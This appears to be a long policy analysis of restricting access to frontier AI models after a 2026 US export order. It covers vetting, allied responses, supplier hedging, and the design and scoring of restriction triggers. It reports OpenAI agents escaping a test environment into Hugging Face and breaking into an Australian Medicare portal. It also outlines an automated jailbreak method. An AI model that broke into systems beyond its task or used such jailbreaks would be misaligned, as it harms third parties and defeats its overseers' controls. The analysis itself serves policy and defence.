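Anthropic's defences are fairly strict. On its developer platform, users in the two higher tiers can't use API keys, the passwords that let software connect to the model. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it won't allow any. If a company exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. Members can't resell access. A firm with separate approval may use Claude to do security work for clients, but those clients must not prompt the model or see its raw output.

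These measures do not stop an approved employee from misusing the model. To address that risk, Anthropic relies mostly on keeping and checking records, though it exempts some customers from data storage. Still, an insider at a vetted firm is not anonymous, unlike an attacker who uses a jailbreak and a false name.

Governments have started to influence these lists too, as the US government did in June with Mythos 5 and, reportedly, GPT-5.6. An intelligence agency may know that an applicant is a front company when the developer doesn't, so some government involvement is useful. But that influence would also let officials reward friendly companies or exclude foreign competitors.

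*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the lack of shared standards makes this worse. Each developer negotiates with Washington alone, and one that the government has just punished has little power to refuse. Hurel asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone excluded from a tier can do about it. She wrote soon after the June order, and Anthropic has since published detailed criteria for its two lower tiers. The public still can't see how the government judges applicants for the highest one.

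Her remedy, borrowed from ordinary computer security, is to give each user only the access their task needs, for a limited time. She accepts that standards bodies are slow, and suggests that developers and governments first agree on minimum published criteria for what a "trusted" user has to show.

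## What happens to countries and defenders that are shut out

Vetting helps only those defenders who are still allowed to apply. Global News reported that Canada's national cyber agency had access to Mythos by 2 June 2026. Ten days later, the American export order ended every partner's access to Mythos 5. Supporters of such restrictions can argue that shutting foreigners out for a while makes everyone safer in the end.

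### The head-start argument

A model that finds software flaws can help attackers sooner than it helps defenders. An attacker needs only one unknown flaw and can use it within hours, while a defender has to find as many as possible, write and test the fixes, and wait for customers to install them. If both sides get the model on the same day, attackers have the advantage for the first few months.

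Denying foreigners access to the model is meant to give the producing state and its partners time to repair their systems before attackers abroad get something comparable. Project Glasswing was based on the same idea. Excluded countries gain something too, because fixes for popular software go to users everywhere. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that even China benefits when companies patch global platforms.

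Restricting a whole country can also block people whom vetting misses, since a reviewer may mistake an intelligence service's front company for a security firm. According to Tech Policy Press, American officials acted partly because they suspected that entities in China could use American models to attack US infrastructure. They had some reason to worry, because the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had used ordinary commercial accounts.

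In an invented example, a software company uses a restricted model and learns of 1,000 serious flaws in its products. Its engineers issue eight fixes a day, and customers take 30 days to install each one. If attackers get a similar model after $L$ days, the company has closed $8(L-30)$ flaws by then, up to the full 1,000:

| Attackers catch up after | Flaws closed by then | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
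| 30 days | 0 | 1,000 |
| 60 days | 240 | 760 |
| 120 days | 720 | 280 |
| 180 days | 1,000 | 0 |

Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months, so restricting access could give defenders a useful head start. But this works only if attackers have no good substitute in the meantime, defenders make repairs in time, and partners are included.

### How the assumptions fared in June

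Attackers had substitutes for some, but not all, of what Mythos 5 could do. The best open-weight model that British and American testers examined in July couldn't complete the most serious kind of exploit, so people without the leading closed models did lack that ability. Many attackers don't need it, though. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. The 2025 group used unsophisticated, largely open-source tools, and the novelty was how many targets it could attack at once. Such an attacker could have carried on in June with GPT-5.5 or a downloaded model.

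Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. The head-start argument can still hold, because it requires only a delay. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that even a restriction that eventually fails can hurt the people it shuts out for months.

It is more doubtful that organisations will fix flaws in time. According to Cody, Glasswing had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws before the shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that frontier models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

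The June order also shortened the head start, because no partner could use Mythos 5 from 12 to 26 June. Two weeks is about 12 per cent of a four-month lead. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the restriction reduced the already shrinking time defenders had. The loss may have been smaller, because teams with a backlog of known flaws could spend the two weeks fixing them.

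The partial release of 26 June restored Mythos only to listed American organisations, leaving out foreign partners. Before the order, Anthropic had given the model to organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as health, power and water, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that on 1 July the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos but had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* reported that euro zone banks appeared to have no access to Mythos, and that none of the Canadian banks it asked would say whether they had it.

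Leaving allies out also weakens the producing state's own head start. At that month's G7 summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that European and American financial systems are interconnected, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). A breach at a bank in Frankfurt can cause problems in New York. Washington could fix this by adding foreign names to a licence, which is much easier than slowing down rival developers.

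### Defenders without the tool

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. Models are making attacks cheaper, while the defensive benefits go to whoever can obtain and operate the best ones. Researchers call poorly funded organisations with old systems "trailing-edge". These organisations face attackers who use AI, but they can't use it well themselves. A whole country can end up in that position if another government's export decision cuts off its defenders' access to frontier models while attackers keep comparable tools.

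Access to AI helps defenders. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about. Developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study in which organisations that used security AI and automation extensively saved over $2 million per breach on average. The study is weaker evidence because these organisations probably have better security teams anyway, and many of the tools are not frontier models.

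An excluded country would probably lose most in the security of software that nobody else uses. Suppose a hospital in Lisbon runs a popular American browser and a booking system from a small local company. An American team with access to Mythos might find the browser's flaws. The hospital would get the fixes, but it would have to install them quickly, before attackers turned them into working exploits. Nobody with access to Mythos would have much reason to examine the booking system.

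Al Carns, a British MP who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, said British hospitals had been piloting the model the Americans shut off, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. If he meant Fable 5, the pilots were at most three days old. American defenders also complained, and more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government. Gloster said a ban on foreign nationals would split security teams, which often include non-citizens, and push people towards workarounds that are harder to monitor.

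Basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so Woodward and Rogoyski call the exposure of those shut out "prospective rather than immediate". The hospital in Lisbon, for example, is probably in more danger for now from an unpatched server than from the lack of Mythos. Much daily defence, such as sorting alerts and deciding which fixes to install first, doesn't need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection from securing its critical systems than from training a model. Hurel, writing for RUSI, also worries that attention to frontier models distracts from login security and phishing.

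### What allies said and what they did

French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the G7 summit, called the order "strictly nationalist", though he thought it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) also reported his warning that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light. He said nobody would buy American AI under that threat, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reported that France was also worried about allies' power, water and hospital networks.

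Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the order showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wanted public purchasing to favour sovereign suppliers, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*. The Dutch politician Geert Wilders called for faster work on Dutch models and wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back. Many European leaders seemed to want both their own models and restored access, though most were less blunt.

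Allied governments first tried to get access restored. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick, under which countries or companies that passed a security check could use the most advanced American models. Hurel writes that nothing conclusive came out of the summit. By 2 July an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a technology dialogue, and the EU had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Its decision to join two weeks after the American cut-off suggests that the EU was not turning away from American suppliers.

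Several programmes that might look like responses to the order started before it. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that Canada had already announced its plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The Commission had already unveiled its technological sovereignty package, and Britain had launched the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April. Hurel mentions a British industry coalition that includes BAE Systems and plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", but Woodward and Rogoyski's source for a similar British consortium dates from 9 June. At the summit, Macron promised more funding for French AI, but AP reported no amount.

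Brian Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie advised businesses to plan for a model becoming unavailable and to consider several models as backup, though he conceded that this could be costly and inefficient. His advice is not evidence that businesses did so.

### Chokepoints and satellites

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that cut-offs drive customers away, starting from a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Farrell and Newman studied global networks, such as the messaging system through which banks arrange payments. A state that controls the hub of such a network can cut others off and watch what passes through, which they call the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect, respectively.

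A few AI companies in two countries are now in a similar position. The June order was an example of the chokepoint effect, and India's reluctance to put sensitive government data through Mythos reflects a fear of the panopticon effect. Each time a state uses its position, everyone else has more reason to look for alternatives.

Woodward and Rogoyski use satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe and China responded by building their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older one, GLONASS. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Even longtime allies didn't fully trust American assurances. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even less credible, because private companies own the models and also answer to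 shareholders and creditors.

The comparison with Galileo helps explain why allies would want an alternative, but it is weaker evidence that they could build one. Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016, but the technology it was copying changed slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a final training run for a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At those rates, if a country needed three years to build its own programme, the cost would rise 14-fold to 43-fold in the meantime ($2.4^3\approx14$ and $3.5^3\approx43$).

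Matching an old model is much cheaper than matching the newest one. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so matching a two-year-old model takes about an eighth of the computing it originally would have. Repeated cut-offs are therefore more likely to produce many cheaper models that trail the frontier than a European equivalent of Mythos.

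Chinese developers already offer such models, the concern behind a July commentary from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, subtitled "Ad Hoc US AI Model Controls Could Help China". Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite it, argue that an unexplained restriction pushes users towards rival suppliers. They add that Beijing could restrict future models too, and its October draft export controls made that risk more concrete. A customer who moves from an American service to a downloaded Chinese model gets a copy that no government can easily switch off, but may not get later versions.

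There is little public evidence that customers have moved to other suppliers because of the June order. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic" suppliers. Showing that the order caused this would require customer or revenue figures from before and after it. Hurel notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face and that Singapore's national programme builds on it, but interest in alternatives predates the order. Chile's president, for example, announced the regional model Latam-GPT in February.

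Woodward and Rogoyski also mention a survey of founders backed by the American start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their everyday AI work on open-weight models, mainly through American hosts or on their own hardware. That shows open models are practical substitutes for many tasks, but a single survey can't show whether the order had any effect. Meanwhile, some foreign users were moving towards Anthropic. India's cyber agency was using Mythos by November, and a software company with a base in Manchester had joined Anthropic's verification programme.

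### What the hedges would have saved in June

The simplest protection against losing access is a second supplier. In June, a company whose software already supported Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 could have switched quickly and lost only Fable's extra ability. Switching to either model would not have helped if the order had covered every American model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. They also recommend testing the switch regularly.

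Governments could also negotiate guarantees like those they use for energy supplies. These would include published criteria for restricting access, consultation before a restriction starts, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier state breaks its promise. According to The Decoder, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can build a competitor to Mythos. In a statement published by the Science Media Center, he argued that Europe should secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

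An exemption for allied governments could have kept Mythos 5 available to Canada's cyber agency, because Anthropic knew its partners by name. The exemption would have done little for the public using Fable 5, since Anthropic couldn't tell a Canadian from a Russian without checking documents. Guarantees of access may also require concessions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

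A supplier's own promise would probably not have preserved access during the June restriction. Hurel points out that Microsoft has told its European customers it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services, but the restriction would probably have ended long before a final ruling. A guarantee would have to bind the American government to be useful in an emergency.

Another proposal is to run models on domestic servers, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Domestic servers alone would not have kept Anthropic's models available in June. The order applied to Anthropic, so customers who used its models through the large cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else. A French data centre offering Fable 5 would also have had to stop, but one running a downloaded model could have continued.

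To make use of domestic servers, a country therefore needs to have stored open weights in advance. In June these could have included Kimi K2.7, which handled some of the same security tasks as Fable in Anthropic's tests. Kimi K2.7 could have kept coding and routine security work going, but it would not have replaced Mythos 5 for finding and exploiting the hardest flaws. The country also needs enough hardware to run the models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for its later Kimi K3, far more than the 18 needed just to hold the weights.

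Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping a local copy because a government can close a download site or hosting service as easily as it can restrict a closed model. The advice became more relevant in July, when reports said the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A local copy also goes out of date, and The Decoder reports that Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep releasing new weights.

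Smaller countries could pool their money and share the hardware. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and help fund four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 chips each. Five of them together would have roughly as many chips as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. These sites were still only plans in June, so they could not have helped then. They would depend on imported chips, so a later export ban could stop them from expanding. But chips already installed would keep working, and countries that couldn't afford their own servers could use them to run stored models.

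## Conditions for starting and ending a restriction

Foreign customers could prepare for a restriction more easily if they knew what would start and end it. A sensible rule would start a restriction only when excluding some people reduces the danger, and end it once the problem is fixed. Both conditions depend on the kind of incident. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, can cause harm without any customer being involved.

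| Incident | Where the fault lies | What a regional restriction can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets past a safeguard | The model's training or its classifiers | Reduce the number of people who can use the bypass |
| A hostile group uses the model | The provider's checks on customers | Exclude the group, if the provider can tell where it is |
| An AI agent goes beyond its task | The limits its developer set | Nothing, if the developer itself runs the agent |
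| Weights leak, or a developer publishes them | The developer's security or its decision to publish | Almost nothing about existing copies |

Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that would presumably have worked equally well in the United States and abroad, so excluding foreigners would have reduced the number of people able to use them without fixing the safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to take Fable off the market for everyone, and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw both models before the letter arrived, which fits this account. It is harder to show that they foresaw the worldwide shutdown. If they did, they used the regional restriction as a legal device, and it had little to do with which users were dangerous.

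A regional restriction most closely targets the cause of an incident when a foreign state's hackers are using the model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But Anthropic's terms already excluded users in China, and the group had used ordinary accounts. Better checks on suspicious accounts would have addressed that failure more directly than another rule against users in China.

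### The break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in a computing environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They seem right about responsibility, since the models had instructions to find complicated routes through a computer system and nobody had reliably enforced a boundary. But a model that takes a route its operators would never have approved is also less reliable than it should be, so better isolation is only part of the fix.

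The other case came to light in September, when Australia's government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

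OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that ministers called the impact minor, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contacts with other government sites as "entirely normal". The later documents contradict him about the Institute, where the agent had tried to get non-public data. A government that acts on the first account of an incident may therefore have to revise its reasons.

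The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Cutting Australians off from ChatGPT would not have stopped it, and neither would an American order against foreign users, because the agent was working for OpenAI. Australia could reduce the danger by protecting its own websites. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible asked for its data to move to a better-protected one.

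OpenAI's response concerned its own operations. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks, and AP reported another pause in September, after further incidents. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This is a kind of exit condition, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the company was also spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reported that OpenAI postponed a new model over safety concerns days after the Australian disclosure.

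The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* lists mandatory safety standards, deadlines for reporting incidents, and a regulator that can test models and penalise companies. The government will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by a model. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* also lists compulsory evaluation of open models and says the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. None of the reported measures restricts access by country.

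Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, came closest to proposing a regional condition. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, she said Australia should tell the big AI companies to follow its rules if they want to operate there. Australia could enforce this by blocking ChatGPT until OpenAI improved its containment. A ban might put pressure on OpenAI, though much of the harm would fall on Australian users.

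An incident cannot trigger a restriction if nobody reports it. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify the Australian authorities until 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in. It sent the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more facts first, and had learned that it is better to share partial information.

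Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time. A rule on regional restrictions would need similar protection. If a developer could lose its foreign customers within hours of reporting an incident, it would have a strong reason to keep investigating before it told anyone.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The existence of a jailbreak is a poor trigger for a restriction because testers find jailbreaks so often. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also jailbroke Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks.

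Part of the reason is a method the institute developed in February. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and adds random distortions to the text until some versions get through. The share that gets through is the score. The attacker then improves the attack text to keep the score high while gradually removing the distortions, until normally worded prompts get through. The method works without access to the model's weights.

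A useful trigger has to measure how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for scoring jailbreaks on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. Reviewers add up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0, which needs no special response, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

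The newest scale of this kind is version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the Frontier Model Forum released in November 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the framework strikingly similar to the earlier document but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria, which are nearly identical to those in the earlier document. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

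Two hypothetical jailbreaks of Heron, a model made by Northgate, illustrate the scoring. In the mild case, someone posts a prompt online that makes Heron run a well-known attack on one outdated forum program. In the severe case, researchers spend heavily on an automated search, find a paragraph that gets past all of Heron's safeguards, and tell only Northgate. A novice who pasted that paragraph in front of a request could have Heron look for unknown flaws in pump controllers, or write ransomware, without further help.

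| Criterion, scored from 0 to 3 | Mild case | Grave case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: what does it add to the tools attackers already have? | 0, since free tools run the same attack | 3, since Heron works as if it had no safeguards |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it allow? | 0, since it works on one program | 3, since it allows unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort does it take? | 3, since a novice can paste the prompt | 3, since a novice can paste the paragraph |
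| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker find it? | 3, since it is public | 0, since finding it takes a costly search |
| Sum | 6 | 9 |

The mild case gets half of the possible points even though it gives attackers nothing new. Anthropic avoids this by stopping the scoring when capability gain is zero, so the mild case is rated CJS-0. The Forum also uses capability gain to limit the rest of the rating.

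If the grave paragraph leaks, its discoverability rises to 3 and the sum to 12, although Heron hasn't changed. A regulator that set its trigger at 10 would have to wait for the leak and might then have little time to act. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this by letting reviewers raise a level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak has no quick fix, or if a narrow jailbreak has already revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

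Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have been severe if nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This moving baseline could also help decide when to end a restriction. Once widely available models can do what the jailbreak unlocked, the restriction no longer withholds much from attackers. The drawback is that an equally harmful jailbreak gets a lower score as downloadable models become more dangerous.

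Amazon's bypass would probably score zero on Anthropic's scale if Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result, but the baseline has some independent support. CNAS published criteria on 26 June, four days before Anthropic first outlined its scale, that also treat already available capabilities as low in severity.

CNAS also scores "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for only one exchange or also for a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported attack, along with variants, and try it on models across the industry. Testing variants would help show how much further a patient user could have pushed Amazon's method.

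CNAS proposes responses ranging from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities and, for the worst cases, ending public access. None of them depends on a user's country.

Testing other companies' models as well makes it harder to single out one company. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A regulator could base the trigger for a restriction on that cost and apply it equally to all companies, regardless of which ones officials favor.

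Any such test needs enough attempts to estimate the success rate precisely. In the original Heron example, a prompt worked in seven of ten tries, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent. If the prompt worked in 70 of 100 tries, the range would narrow to about 60 to 78 per cent.

These scales also cover only jailbreaks, so they would not apply to the Medicare breach, in which nobody had jailbroken the agent. A trigger for that kind of incident would have to depend on something else, such as whether an agent entered another organisation's systems and whether its developer can show that it has closed the route the agent used.

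### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT in Italy and published the conditions OpenAI had to meet to restore it. On 20 March, the Garante received a report of a data breach affecting ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. On 31 March, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company would "of course defer" and would no longer offer ChatGPT in Italy (The Decoder, 2023).

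OpenAI asked for a meeting. On 11 April the Garante issued a second decision, which suspended the first as long as OpenAI met certain conditions, according to an article on Mondaq. iubenda's *OpenAI to lift ban on ChatGPT in Italy*, from a company that sells privacy software, describes the main ones:

- publish a notice explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data and what rights people have, and show it to Italian users;
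- rely on consent or legitimate interest as the legal basis for training on personal data;
- add an age gate, and plan an age-verification system, due by 30 September, to keep out children under 13 and older minors without parental consent;
- run a public information campaign, agreed with the Garante, about the use of personal data for training.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after 28 days offline there and 17 days after the second decision. This was two days before the deadline that Fortune (2023) reported for most of the conditions. The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, and the two sides negotiated its terms privately. So publishing the conditions doesn't necessarily bring a service back sooner, but it lets other developers check their own products against them.

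Italy's regulator, the Garante, restored access to OpenAI's service before deciding whether the company had broken the law. Its investigation continued alongside a task force of European data protection authorities, and OpenAI's age-verification system was not due for another five months.

Italy's restriction matched the harm more closely than the American one did. The Garante protects people in Italy, and blocking ChatGPT there stopped OpenAI from collecting more of their data through it. Some people elsewhere also benefited, because OpenAI gave additional information to users and non-users across Europe and, in some cases, beyond it, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

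The conditions were less closely tied to the incident. A data breach had prompted the Garante to act, but the main conditions dealt with notices, legal grounds and children. Computer Weekly reports that the regulator's reasons for the ban had included the lack of a legal basis and of age checks, so OpenAI at least knew what to fix. It could also meet most of the demands by publishing information and adding a form. A developer that has to show that a classifier resists attack has a harder task and is less certain to succeed.

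### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger starts a restriction whenever an incident crosses a published threshold. Developers can test against the threshold before release, foreign customers can judge their risk, and officials can't easily use the trigger to punish a company they dislike. Transformer suspected such a motive in June because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic.

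But an automatic trigger also lets outsiders start a restriction. If any universal jailbreak were enough to trigger one, a rival company could hire people to find a jailbreak, and a hostile government could publish one to cut its enemies' allies off from the model. Developers would also have less reason to look for weaknesses. Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a public programme, and it might hesitate to invite them if a valid report could shut down its foreign business.

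Discretion lets officials consider things a score misses, such as whether someone is already using the jailbreak. But it also requires companies and customers to trust officials who may be poorly informed or under political pressure.

A rule could combine the two by making only the review automatic. Once a jailbreak reached a set score, the agency would have to decide within, say, 48 hours whether to restrict the model, and publish the score with its decision. A rival could then force a review but not a shutdown. Similarly, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks.

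### Expiry dates and staged returns

The June licence requirement had no end date. An open-ended restriction prevents a developer from waiting it out, but it also lets officials leave it in place without explaining why. With an expiry date, they have to decide again whether to keep it. If the June order had lapsed after 14 days unless Commerce renewed it with published reasons, the department would have had to decide by 26 June. It partly relented that day even without a deadline.

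An expiry date has drawbacks too. A developer may delay a repair if it expects officials to let the restriction lapse, and officials may come to renew restrictions out of habit. The flaw may also remain when the restriction expires. To limit these problems, a rule could allow one renewal on the original evidence and require new evidence for any later renewal.

The time open-weight models take to catch up suggests a limit on how long a restriction meant to keep a capability from attackers should last. After about four to seven months, attackers can probably download a comparable model, so officials should have to show that the restricted model still offers attackers more. This limit doesn't apply to restrictions imposed because of a fault in containment, since an agent that escapes its test environment remains dangerous however good other models are.

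Access can also return in stages, as it did in June. This limits the damage if the repair fails, but a small first stage may show little about whether the repair works. Suppose that attackers in the fifty-four countries cut off from Heron would try the old bypass 100 times a week, spread evenly across the countries, and that the new classifier misses 2 per cent of attempts. If Northgate first restores access in five countries, it will see about nine attempts in the first week, with about an 83 per cent chance that none succeeds ($0.98^9\approx0.83$).

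Restoring access one country at a time also requires someone to choose which countries go first, and a government may favor its allies. Northgate could instead restore access by function. Heron could resume translation and ordinary office work in all fifty-four countries once a classifier blocked everything related to hacking, and the blocked functions could return after testing. On the first day, most harmless users would regain most of what they had lost. A broad classifier would still block some legitimate programming, as Anthropic's did after June.

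### Evidence and the burden of proof

Officials have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Publishing a jailbreak would show others how to use it, and revealing how an agency discovered a foreign group's accounts would help the group hide. But a developer can't fix a fault that officials won't describe, and outsiders can't judge the strength of the case without seeing the evidence. Anthropic complained in June that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

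The agency could give the developer the full evidence, publish only the score and the kind of harm, and let independent experts read the rest. Anthropic did something similar informally in June, when it showed the report on the jailbreak to Katie Moussouris. Moussouris said the company was not paying her, according to Willison's blog on software and AI (2026). It would still be better for the government or a court to choose the expert, because a company can pick someone likely to agree with it.

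Outside experts can also warn that an exit condition may do harm. Willison quotes an assessment that removing the ability behind the June prompts would make the model worse at fixing bugs. If so, requiring Anthropic to block those prompts completely would have made the model less useful to defenders.

The burden of proof determines who bears the risk when the evidence is unclear. If the state must prove that a model is dangerous before it acts, a harmful model may stay available while officials gather evidence. Developers can slow that work. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, set their own timetables for repairs, and don't guarantee to act on any particular finding.

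It is more reasonable to divide the burden of proof between the state and the company than to place it all on the company. The state would have to reproduce the incident before imposing a restriction, and the company would have to pass a defined test to end it. The company is better placed to prove a repair because it has the model, the records and the engineers. The test needs to define "safe" because probably no model can resist every jailbreak, and without a definition the company could not meet the requirement.

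Even a defined test makes mistakes. In the original Heron example, access returns if fewer than five of 501 prompts get through, counting the original and its 500 variations. If each prompt has the same independent chance of getting through, the results are:

| Share of such prompts that really get through | Chance that Heron passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent |
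| 2 per cent | 3 per cent |

A classifier that misses 1 per cent of these prompts would pass slightly less than half the time, so whether fifty-four countries got Heron back would depend largely on luck. Using more prompts would reduce this problem. A classifier that misses 2 per cent would rarely pass a single test, but if Northgate could take ten independent tests without changing anything, it would have about a one-in-four chance of passing at least one. The laboratory should therefore allow a retake only after Northgate has changed the classifier. It should also write new variations for each test and keep them secret until then, because otherwise Northgate could train the classifier to recognise those 501 prompts and little else.

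## Whether a restriction is proportionate

A restriction can have a published trigger and a fair exit test and still do more harm than the incident would have done. European lawyers judge this with the test of proportionality. The EU's Court of Justice set it out in *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. It has three steps:

1. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can actually help achieve a legitimate aim.
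2. It must be necessary. If several measures would work, the authority has to choose the least burdensome.
3. It must be balanced, so that its disadvantages aren't out of proportion to its aim.

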